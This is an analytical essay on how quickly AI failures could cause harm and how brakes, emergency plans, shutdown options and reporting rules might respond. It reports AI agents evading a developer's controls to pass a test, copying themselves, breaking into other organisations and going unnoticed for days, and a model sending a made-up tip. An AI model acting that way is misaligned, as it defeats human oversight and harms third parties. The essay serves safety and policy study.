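People who miss a signal lose a lot of time because they then have to wait for another one. After OpenAI's staff misjudged the alert of 27 June, nothing prompted them to investigate properly until the agents overloaded an internal system on 4 July, a week later. Responding faster at that point could not have made up for the lost week.

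Staff misread alerts partly because most alerts are false. Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 agent sessions a day, one of which is dangerous. If it catches 99 per cent of dangerous sessions and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of harmless ones, it will raise about 100 false alarms a day, and only about one alarm in a hundred will be real. Someone who ignored every alarm would be right about 99 per cent of the time but would miss every dangerous session the monitor caught.

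The FAA avoided this problem because its rule for unreliable data did not require anyone to find the cause before acting. Stopping a test run would probably have cost OpenAI far less than the ground stop cost the airlines, but OpenAI's staff had no comparable rule.

### Automatic trading halts

An automatic brake cuts the time needed for detection and decision to almost nothing, because people decide in advance when they set the limit. The best-known examples are the circuit breakers on American stock exchanges, which regulators introduced after the crash of October 1987. Trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close. It stops for another 15 minutes at 13 per cent, and for the rest of the day at 20 per cent. The 15-minute halts do not apply after 3:25 p.m.

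The Flash Crash of 2010 did not trigger the market-wide halt then in force, which required a fall of at least 10 per cent. Regulators have since added limits for individual stocks. Shares in most large companies can trade only within 5 per cent of their average price over the previous five minutes, and most other shares within 10 per cent. If a stock's price stays at the edge of that range for 15 seconds, trading in it pauses for five minutes.

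These halts protect the market as a whole, but a single firm can fail long before they apply. If Knight Capital had automatically enforced its $2 million account limit in 2012, the limit would have taken effect in less than a second, based on the average rate at which the unwanted positions grew.

The evidence that market-wide halts calm traders is mixed. Halts stopped American trading four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to the Covid-19 pandemic. On three of those days, the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt. A working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market and done no harm, but its members were exchanges and trading firms that run the system. The group may still be right, since nobody can know how far prices would have fallen without the halts.

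China's experience was much worse. On 4 January 2016 it introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if prices fell 5 per cent and closed the market for the day if they fell 7 per cent. Prices reached both limits that day and again three days later, when the market was open for less than half an hour. The limits were so close together that after the first halt, investors had good reason to sell before the market closed for the day. Regulators abandoned the scheme within a week.

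Halts can also spread trouble from one investment to another. On 24 August 2015, the limits on individual American stocks and funds paused trading nearly 1,300 times, mostly in funds that hold many different shares. Traders normally keep a fund's price in line with the shares it holds, but they could not do this reliably when trading in some of those shares kept stopping. Some funds briefly sold for far less than their holdings were worth.

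### Brakes in power grids and software updates

Power grids need much faster automatic shutoffs than stock markets. A protective relay measures the current and voltage on a line and can disconnect it within about a tenth of a second of a short circuit, before the heat wrecks equipment that might take a year to replace. Other relays cut off customers when demand exceeds supply. On 4 November 2006 the European grid split into three parts, and the western part was short of power. Relays cut off about 15 million households, which kept the power on for everyone else. Operators restored normal service in about two hours.

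A relay measures only its own part of the grid, so it can protect a line while making the wider failure worse. In August 2003 a relay in Ohio responded to heavy current and low voltage as if they were a short circuit and disconnected an important line. The cascade that caused the North American blackout followed within minutes. The generators that disconnected in Spain and Portugal in April 2025 made the failure there worse in much the same way.

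AI systems could fail in a similar way. Suppose a hundred banks each have a rule that disconnects a misbehaving AI supplier and switches to a backup. Each rule might be sensible on its own, but if all the banks switch to the same backup, they could overload it within seconds. Testing one bank's rule would not reveal the problem.

Software companies can limit the harm from a bad update by sending it to a small share of machines first. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty file to 1 per cent of the machines it eventually disabled and then waited, it would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. But waiting also delays protection for the other 99 per cent, which is risky because criminals sometimes exploit a new weakness within hours.

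Staged releases also catch only the faults that appear during the first stage. CrowdStrike's July file crashed computers immediately, so even a short wait after the first stage would have exposed the fault. But the underlying mismatch had caused no trouble in four earlier files. A new AI model might similarly work well for its first thousand customers and fail only when share prices collapse.

A waiting period can also protect people who install software. Programmers can set some tools to ignore any package published in the past day. This setting would have blocked the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published, because the package was available for only about an hour.

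### Emergency plans for AI

Most of these brakes guard against failures that engineers had already seen. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) asks what could serve as a brake if AI systems were operating outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely difficult. His plans are for catastrophes, so they apply mainly to the third level of severity (mass death) and the fourth (extinction or permanent loss of control).

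Gruetzemacher recommends different responses to accidents and to hostile AI. An accident, such as many agents reacting to one another too fast for people to follow, should stop once the agents are separated. He proposes doing this with automatic circuit breakers, for example by limiting how many decisions an agent can make in a given time. A hostile AI would adapt to people's responses, so he prefers deliberate steps against it. Each step would need approval from a higher authority and would stay in place until people had confirmed that the threat was over.

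He also sorts responses into three classes by how much infrastructure they shut down. Class 0 affects one data centre at most. Class 1 restricts important infrastructure, for example by disconnecting parts of a network. Class 2 shuts down essential services such as electricity over a wide area, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

It may be hard to tell an accident from a hostile AI in time. The agents in July deliberately got around OpenAI's controls, but they were trying to pass a test, and investigators needed weeks to establish that. People who had to know an AI's motives before choosing a response could easily act too late. An automatic brake on unusual activity would gain some time whatever the motive.

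Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework, although detection was by far the slowest step at OpenAI in July. He says people would need to be extremely confident that a threat is real before a Class 2 shutdown, and accepts that they may not reach that confidence quickly. He therefore suggests that a shutdown might have to begin by default if nobody could reach the people in charge. Under that rule, a false alarm during a communications failure could cut off electricity to millions of people.

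Somani, Friedman and colleagues at RAND (2025) found that the thresholds for ordinary responses are unclear too. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, they report no agreement on which warning signs matter most and no clear threshold for treating an incident as an emergency. They recommend that developers agree on when to escalate and practise doing so. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI has gained control of substantial resources before anyone detects it.

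Table-top exercises suggest that this uncertainty could waste time. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members responding to criminals who used a fictional, government-backed model for cyberattacks. In the second round, a rival model with similar abilities appeared that anyone could download, so putting pressure on the first developer no longer solved the problem. Without agreed thresholds, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of how dangerous its model was.

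*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an American exercise, run four times, in which AI agents launched a worldwide cyberattack. Participants argued over whether China, terrorists, an AI acting alone or someone else was responsible, and they wanted incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed. A government that guessed wrong could make things worse, for instance by retaliating against a country that was also under attack.

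The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a similar exercise in Washington, which began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company. Its organisers concluded that existing ways of handling a crisis may not suit AI's speed and ambiguity. One participant complained that there was "no plan, no manual". These exercises are good evidence that officials lack agreed rules. They are weaker evidence of how long officials would take to act in a real emergency, because the organisers chose how much information to release and when, and participants knew that nobody would suffer if they waited.

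The same institute's scale of warning levels runs from 0 for normal operation to 5 for an emergency. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) bases the scale on seven types of behaviour, including deception, resistance to shutdown and taking resources without permission. At Level 1, these behaviours appear only in research. By Level 4, AI systems have caused measurable harm and are undermining safety controls.

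The July attack would be hard to place on this scale. It began in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1, but it did measurable harm to another company, which suggests Level 4. The scale would save time in an emergency only if people had settled such cases beforehand. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to emerge gradually, so the scale may work better for tracking a trend over months. They acknowledge that at the most serious levels, people may have too little time to stop a problem after detecting it.

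Zhang and colleagues report that China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Separate guidelines for companies set four levels of severity and recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. But Zhang and colleagues say that most of China's AI rules target harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that preparations for a catastrophe remain underdeveloped.

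### Shutting down a rogue AI as a last resort

While a dangerous AI runs only in a known data centre, its owner can stop it by cutting the power. This no longer works once the AI has working copies that the owner cannot reach. Gruetzemacher describes a short period in which an AI has escaped control but still depends on computers that people can identify. In the Palisade test, an agent took about 50 minutes per successful copy, so this period could be less than an hour for a model of that size. The most capable models are much larger and need specialised computers, so the period would probably be longer for them.

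In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do after that chance had passed. He assumes that the AI has spread around the world or soon will, and that it threatens the survival of the government or of people generally. His paper gives few times, so most of the times below are rough estimates.

| Option | Time to take effect | Likely damage | Main weakness |
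|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space | Under an hour for the first, longer for a full set | Electricity, computers and communications across whole regions, and possibly nuclear war | Buildings may protect the AI's computers |
| Withdrawing internet routes | Minutes, once the largest network companies act | Payments, emergency services and industry | Most of those companies are probably outside the US |
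| Switching off the internet's central address directory | About a day | Access to most websites and services | The AI could use numerical addresses |
| Disconnecting cables and exchange points | Probably days or longer | Most long-distance internet traffic | There are too many alternative routes |
| Sending other AI systems to attack it | Unknown | Unpredictable, since these could also escape control | Nobody has built one for this purpose |

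A nuclear explosion in space produces an electromagnetic pulse that can destroy electronics on the ground without the blast reaching anyone. The strongest part of the pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States at close to full strength would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The atmosphere would have to recover between explosions, and nobody knows how long that would take.

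A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse about tenfold, so the AI's data centres might survive better than the power lines people depend on. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the missiles for an attack and fire their own.

Turning off the internet worldwide would do less physical damage, but one country probably could not do it alone, because it would need the cooperation of companies in many countries. Egypt's government shut down the internet within its own borders in January 2011, when the main providers went offline within about 15 minutes of one another. The directory that turns website names into numerical addresses is an easier target, because nine of the twelve organisations that run its central servers are based in the United States. But many other computers keep copies of its records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day.

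More than 1,000 exchange points connect the world's networks. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 most important exchange points, along with some groups of undersea cables, could disrupt most internet traffic. A clever AI might still find other routes, and people would have to coordinate their response without the internet.

None of the shutdown methods would remove an AI from the computers it had already reached. Gruetzemacher warns that it could leave dormant copies on ordinary people's devices, ready to restart when the network returned. Vermeer suggests using other AI programs to hunt it down or compete with it for computing power, and thinks this might work better than the other options. Defenders could give these programs entire data centres, while a rogue AI might have to steal its computing power. But a program with enough freedom to defeat a rogue AI might be just as hard to control.

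Vermeer concludes that these tools are unlikely to work reliably, so preventing such an AI matters more than planning to defeat it. Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, is more hopeful about preparation. He recommends putting physical off switches on energy systems, fitting autonomous machines with locks that only people can open, and securing supplies of food and medicine. Leaders might cut off a network sooner if they knew people would survive without it, though the supplies themselves would not stop an AI.

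### Why reporting deadlines cannot stop an hour-long failure

The table compares the main deadlines for reporting AI incidents under California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's rules. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Developers of the most capable models can use the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. The AI Act also sets separate deadlines for high-risk systems, such as those that help run power grids, but the duties for these systems do not apply yet.

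| Rule | Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Bill 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| Senate Bill 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
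| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death | 10 days |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Most other serious incidents | 15 days |

Even the shortest reporting deadline, 24 hours, is much longer than an hour-long failure, and it generally runs only from when the developer learns of the incident. OpenAI recognised its own part in the July attack nine days after the first theft, so if a 72-hour rule had applied, its report could have arrived twelve days after that theft.

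Shortening the reporting deadlines to an hour would probably do little to help stop a failure. Staff would have to write a report while still trying to stop it, and an official who received the report could not switch off a company's servers any faster than the company could. Reports are more useful for warning others, finding patterns across companies and working out how to prevent the next failure. For example, a regulator with reports from both OpenAI and Hugging Face might have connected their investigations before the companies did.

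Reporting rules may also miss the most useful warnings. Gomez, Harré and colleagues point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (2026) that the EU AI Act and Senate Bill 53 mostly require a report only after harm has occurred. The signs of trouble at OpenAI in May and June involved no harm to anyone outside the company, so such rules might not have covered them. Senate Bill 53 has an exception for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but lawyers could dispute whether that exception applied.

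Gomez and colleagues suggest copying the World Health Organization, which requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox immediately. For AI, they would require an immediate report if, for instance, a developer lost control of a model or a model helped someone make a biological weapon. They also criticise rules that treat each incident separately. When production was at its peak, xAI's chatbot Grok made about 6,700 sexualised images of people an hour without their consent. No single image would have counted as a severe incident, but together they clearly did serious harm.

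### Automated defence and human judgement

If an attack can succeed in minutes, an automatic defence may be the only kind fast enough to stop it. Each machine infected by the Slammer worm, for example, infected another about every 12 seconds. In an unconfirmed account, David Kennedy describes a company that lost its data in 14 minutes and noticed hours later. People can write the rules for an automatic defence, but such attacks move too fast for them to approve each step it takes.

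Automated defence can also be too slow. In 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a contest in which AI systems found and repaired flaws in software. They took about 45 minutes per task on average. That is quick for a repair and might be enough against an attacker who needs hours to explore a network, but Slammer infected almost every machine it could in ten minutes. To stop something that fast, a defence has to disconnect machines first and repair them later.

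A fast defence can also do a lot of damage by mistake. In April 2010 an update caused McAfee's antivirus software to flag an essential part of Windows as a virus and remove it, so computers around the world kept restarting. An attacker who understood an automatic defence could cause this kind of damage by imitating an attack to trigger the defence, or could avoid triggering it by keeping their activity just below its threshold.

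Keeping a person involved does not prevent these mistakes if that person has too little time to think. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft and killed both crew members. The system had identified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and its operators had about a minute to decide. Less than two weeks later, another Patriot battery killed an American pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the system was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust it. They could have refused to fire, but they had little reason or time to doubt its identifications.

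The claim that only automated defence can match automated attack is therefore strongest when the response causes little disruption and is easy to undo. A bank can freeze a transfer for ten minutes, and a company can cancel a password or pause an agent, then let a person decide whether to restart it. A false alarm would waste some time and irritate customers. OpenAI could have used this kind of pause in June, when its staff were unsure whether the alert mattered.

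The argument for responding automatically is weaker when the response is more destructive. Cutting off a city's electricity can kill people even if the alarm was real, and nobody can recall a missile after launch. Officers in 1979 and 1983 had only minutes to question false warnings of nuclear attack, and an automatic response would have given them no time to do so.

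## What the absence of a sudden AI catastrophe shows

So far nobody has had to use these defences against an AI system that was killing large numbers of people. Some sceptics conclude that a sudden catastrophe is unlikely. The strength of that conclusion depends on how good the record is and on whether people who fear such a catastrophe would have expected one by now. It applies only to the third level of severity (mass death) and the fourth (extinction or permanent loss of human control), because AI has already caused quick losses at the first.

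### What the records contain

There seems to be no confirmed case in which a failure of modern AI killed dozens of people, whether in an hour or over several years. The best-known collection of cases is the AI Incident Database, which gathers reports from the public and experts. In September 2026 its front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, included case number 1,697, in which a California police officer used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing. Most people would call that misuse by a person.

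The database's earliest entries also include the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. If the flight-control program in those aircraft counts as AI, then AI has already caused mass death within minutes. Most people wouldn't count it, because it followed fixed rules, but the claim that AI has never caused mass death depends partly on the definition of AI.

Most recorded cases are much less serious. Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT’s presence in AI incident reports signals for safety* (2026) describes an analysis of the 346 incidents the database recorded for 2025. More than half (179) involved faked voices, videos or images of real people, and 37 involved unsafe or violent content, including cases linked to self-harm and violent crime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 experts, covers evidence published before December 2025. The harms it lists from unreliable AI include medical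 misdiagnoses, mistakes in legal briefs and financial losses.

Reported AI incidents became more serious in 2026, but still none caused mass deaths. In June, an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government agency. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #82* calls this the first known attack of its kind on a government.

### How much the records miss

Companies know of many more incidents than the public does. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) cites an Axios report that AI developers had counted tens of thousands of incidents involving agents, most of them not known to have caused harm outside the companies. Even 10,000 would be about six times as many as the AI Incident Database had ever recorded.

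Reports can also arrive late. According to AI Central's *Profitable Panic*, OpenAI took 84 days to tell the Australian government that an agent had opened private files on a health statistics website. This appears to be the June incident. In July an Anthropic model sent a made-up tip about an unsolved murder to a website, and Anthropic didn't discover this until 28 September.

An event is recorded as an AI failure only if someone notices the harm, finds out that an AI system was involved, and shows that the system contributed to the harm. The last step is often the hardest. For example, 16-year-old Adam Raine died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT that allegedly made his distress worse, but OpenAI denies that its chatbot contributed. Most of the entries for 2025 don't name the AI system involved.

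Slow harms are the easiest to miss. If 10 million people followed bad medical advice from one model, and it killed one extra patient in every 10,000, about 1,000 people would die, but in so many different places that nobody might connect the deaths. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* uses a language model to rate the severity of entries in the AI Incident Database, and one of its levels is "catastrophic". But it rates one incident at a time, so it misses harm that builds up across many. According to the taxonomy, voluntary reporting also skews the sample. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a separate monitor of AI incidents to give governments better evidence.

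These gaps matter much less for sudden disasters. If 50 people died in an hour, investigators would look for the cause, and they would now ask early whether AI was involved, as they did on the evening of the ground stop. They might take weeks to find out, particularly if an agent had attacked from another company's computers. Still, it is fairly well established that no sudden AI catastrophe has happened, though less certain that no slow one has.

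### The sceptic's argument

In 2023 David Sacks, an investor who later became the White House's adviser on AI, complained on the *All-In* podcast about "AI fear porn". He said that the doomsday scenarios were "not going to play out overnight" and would "take a while". A November 2025 review of the podcast's predictions marked this one as correct because no catastrophe had happened.

Sacks's remark can mean that no disaster would come soon, or that any disaster would unfold slowly. Two and a half years without a disaster support the first claim, but they provide no evidence about how fast a disaster would unfold, because none occurred. Someone who expected a sudden catastrophe in 2035 would also have predicted no disaster in 2025.

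By August 2025 Sacks had a different argument, which did not rely on the absence of a catastrophe so far. He expected openly available models and many specialised products to prevent a single superintelligence from dominating (Fortune, 2025). People can check this without waiting for a disaster by looking at how far the leading developer is ahead of the others.

In *Will AI Destroy the World?*, Miron gives six historical examples of failed predictions about technology and concludes that people overestimate harm and underestimate their ability to adapt. He says this time could be different, but he would bet against it.

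Only two of Miron's examples are warnings of harm. In 1946 a committee of scientists led by Albert Einstein warned that nuclear weapons would destroy civilisation, and in the 1960s people feared that automation would cause mass unemployment. The other four are predictions by experts that home computers, the internet or the iPhone would never matter much. These experts underestimated a new technology, so their predictions are poor evidence that people exaggerate what AI will do. Miron also chose failed predictions and left out warnings that came true, such as those about asbestos and the ozone layer.

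### What four quiet years can rule out

A simple calculation shows how much a quiet period can prove. Suppose that catastrophes happen at random at a constant average rate of r a year. The chance of seeing none in T years is then:

P(none) = e^(−rT)

When an event hasn't happened, statisticians often set an upper limit on its rate by finding the rate at which there would have been only a 5 per cent chance of seeing none. For a yearly rate r over T years, setting e^(−rT) to 0.05 gives rT = 3.0, so the limit is about 3/T. Counting from ChatGPT's release four years ago, at the end of November 2022, T is 4 and the limit is 0.75 a year, or one catastrophe every 16 months.

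That limit is very weak, because a technology that caused mass death once every 16 months would be within it and clearly unsafe. Bringing the limit down to one catastrophe in ten years would take 30 years without one. Even Miron's best example, the 80 years without a nuclear war since 1946, gives a limit of about one war every 27 years.

The same formula can compare two rates. If the true rate is zero, four quiet years are certain. If it is 0.1 a year, the chance of four quiet years is e^(−0.4), or 67 per cent. Four quiet years are therefore only 1.5 times as likely if the rate is zero (100/67). Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a 40 per cent chance, down from 50.

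| Rate of catastrophes | Chance of four quiet years | How strongly quiet years favour a zero rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 a year | 2% | 55 to 1 |
| 0.75 a year | 5% | 20 to 1 |
| 0.1 a year | 67% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 0.01 a year | 96% | 1.04 to 1 |

The record is therefore good evidence against the view that AI would cause a catastrophe every year, but few prominent people held that view in 2022. Miron quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who did much of the early work behind today's AI, as giving a 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction within 30 years. If that risk were spread evenly over the 30 years, the chance of four years without extinction would be 97 to 99 per cent.

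Extinction poses a further difficulty because nobody would be left to record it. Any generation that looks back will find that humanity has survived so far, however great the danger was. Philosophers disagree about how much to allow for this.

AI Central also objects that the press reports AI failures much as it reports plane crashes, and ignores the far more common occasions when nothing goes wrong. This is a fair point about how reliable AI is in ordinary use, but it doesn't help much in judging the risk of rare catastrophes. If people had used AI a billion times without a catastrophe, the same calculation would put the limit at three catastrophes per billion uses. Up to three catastrophes in another billion uses next year would still be consistent with that record.

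### Why the early years count for less

These calculations assume a constant rate, which is probably wrong. In late 2022 ChatGPT could write text but could not run programs or send e-mails on its own, so it could hardly have caused a sudden disaster without a person to carry out its suggestions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would increase more than a hundredfold in four years. Companies have also given agents more access and run many more of them.

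Suppose the rate of catastrophes doubled each year and reached 0.1 in the fourth year. The expected number over the four years would be 0.0125 + 0.025 + 0.05 + 0.1, or about 0.19, and the chance of no catastrophe would be 83 per cent. If the doubling continued for another four years, the expected number in that period would be 3, and the chance of no catastrophe would be 5 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they show how a dangerous trend could begin with several quiet years.

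The rate could also fall. Airlines now carry far more passengers than in 1970 and have far fewer fatal crashes per flight, because engineers and regulators learned from earlier crashes. AI developers might lower the rate in a similar way, but the years without a catastrophe don't show whether they have.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that the AI systems of 2025 lacked the abilities needed to escape human control permanently. If that is right, people who fear such an escape and people who dismiss it should both have expected none before 2026, so its absence is not evidence for either side.

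Some experts think this changed during 2026. ABC Color's *El jaqueo de OpenAI a Hugging Face refleja pérdida de control* (2026) reports on a United Nations panel of 40 experts that studied July's attack on Hugging Face. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control of AI: a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. He thinks a real system met all three that summer. The damage was limited. But if the relevant period began only this summer, it has lasted about half a year, so the 3/T limit would be six catastrophes a year, which rules out almost nothing.

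In their study of podcast guests, Truong and colleagues found that people on opposite sides of the argument about extinction disagreed about what would happen next and what would cause it, but rarely about present facts. This may be why the absence of a sudden AI catastrophe changes so few minds.

### Who has to prove what

A sceptic can fairly reply that this reasoning makes the fear of catastrophe impossible to refute, and that no outcome can then count as evidence for it. If nothing happens, people who hold this fear can say that AI is not yet capable enough, or that it is hiding until it can win. If something small goes wrong, they can call it a warning.

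Probability theory sets a limit on this way of arguing. If an event would make you more confident in a claim, its absence has to make you less confident. Suppose you think there is a 20 per cent chance that AI is on course for a catastrophe. You also think there is a 10 per cent chance of a serious incident this year, which would raise your estimate to 50 per cent. Your estimate after a quiet year, x, then has to satisfy:

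0.20 = 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × x

This gives x = 16.7 per cent. A quiet year should therefore lower everyone's estimate slightly. Sceptics who lower their estimate after quiet years should also raise it, at least a little, after the July attack.

Predictions with dates are easier to test, and several people have made them. In September, Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, put the chance of a catastrophic loss of human control at 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three, as Webtekno's *OpenAI Yönetim Kurulu Üyesinden Korkutan Uyarı* reports. He said these were personal judgements, not based on a precise model. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, gave a 20 per cent chance that AI with the wrong goals would make normal life impossible within a year.

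Even these predictions take time to test. On Christiano's figures, three quiet years are 85 per cent likely, so he could reasonably keep much the same view after them. If Shlegeris repeated his prediction every year, the chance of five quiet years in a row would be 33 per cent on his figures. Such a run would be about three times as likely if there were no danger. It would be a good reason to trust his forecasts less, but not enough to dismiss them.

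Sceptics also say that the burden of proof lies with whoever claims there is a danger. This is a sensible rule about what to believe, because people can invent dangers faster than anyone can disprove them. Someone who claims that AI could kill millions of people within an hour should have to explain how, with evidence for each step. This applies even when the stakes are enormous, because otherwise people could justify any precaution against any disaster they could imagine.

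But the claim that AI is safe enough to run a power grid also needs evidence, and four years without a sudden catastrophe do not prove it. In dangerous industries, the burden of proof usually falls on the company that wants to go ahead. A drug company, for example, has to test a medicine and give regulators the evidence before selling it. Some AI developers have begun to mention "safety cases", which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

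The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. They may adopt useless or harmful rules if they act early, but may leave people unprotected if they wait for proof. How much evidence they need before acting depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do, as it does with emergency shutdowns.

### Whether small incidents predict large ones

We might learn more about the risk of a catastrophe from smaller incidents than from years without a catastrophe. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Many safety managers concluded that preventing small accidents would prevent large ones too. Heinrich's original records are lost, so nobody can check his figures, and later researchers found different ratios.

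His idea works best when large and small events have the same cause, as with earthquakes. Earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each step up the magnitude scale, so seismologists can use the number of small ones to estimate how often large ones will happen.

Industrial disasters often have different causes from everyday injuries. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel found that BP had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that the refinery's processes were safe. But wearing gloves and holding handrails doesn't stop a tower from overfilling with fuel. On 20 April 2010, managers visited the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig partly to congratulate its crew on seven years without a serious injury. The rig exploded that evening, killing 11 people.

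People also tend to take a near miss as evidence of safety, even when only luck prevented the harm. In 2008 Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley published experiments in which volunteers decided whether a Mars rover should keep driving through a dust storm. Volunteers who heard that the rover had survived earlier storms were more willing to drive on than those who hadn't, although both groups had the same information about the odds of damage.

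A near miss is evidence of both danger and safety, because some protections failed and at least one held. Suppose that a catastrophe requires an AI agent to escape from its test environment, avoid detection for a day, take control of dangerous equipment, and defeat that equipment's safety devices. If each step has a one in ten chance of succeeding, an attempt succeeds once in 10,000 times. If an incident shows that the first two steps nearly always succeed, the chance rises a hundredfold, to about one in 100, but this estimate still depends on two steps that the incident did not test.

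The July attack fits this pattern fairly well. It is strong evidence that agents can break out of a test, work together and go unnoticed by their owner for days. It provides almost no evidence about whether they could open a dam or release a poison, because Hugging Face controls nothing of that kind. Faked videos of celebrities make up a much larger share of the recorded incidents and provide even less evidence about sudden mass death.

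AI Central argues that the 2026 incidents looked less alarming on closer inspection. For example, a spam filter caught the false murder tip, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found that OpenAI's agents had not altered any content that readers see. These findings are a good reason not to treat the incidents as small catastrophes. But a spam filter catching a harmless message is weak evidence that other protections would stop a determined attack.

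### What should change a fair reader's mind

Some observations would be much more informative than another quiet year. These should make a sudden catastrophe seem more likely:

- An AI agent disrupts a whole country less than an hour after its first harmful act.
- Investigators find that an agent prepared an attack for months and left no sign that a competent team could have noticed.
- Agents copy themselves across well-defended company networks, with a doubling time of minutes.
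- An agent gains control of dangerous industrial equipment that its owner never meant it to reach.

These should make it seem less likely:

- Agents work for several years in banks, power companies and hospitals with wide permissions, and compulsory reporting reveals few serious failures.
- Developers repeatedly detect and stop misbehaving agents within minutes, in surprise drills that outsiders run.
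- Skilled testers give the most capable models months to get from an office network to dangerous equipment, and the models keep failing for reasons that greater intelligence would not remove.
- The number of serious incidents per agent falls while the agents become more capable.

The total number of reported incidents is poor evidence that AI is either dangerous or safe. It would rise if AI became more dangerous, but also if more people used AI or companies became more honest. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more concerned that people will use AI to oppress and kill one another. A catastrophe of that kind would also count against the sceptics if it happened within an hour, even though the AI had done exactly what its owner wanted.
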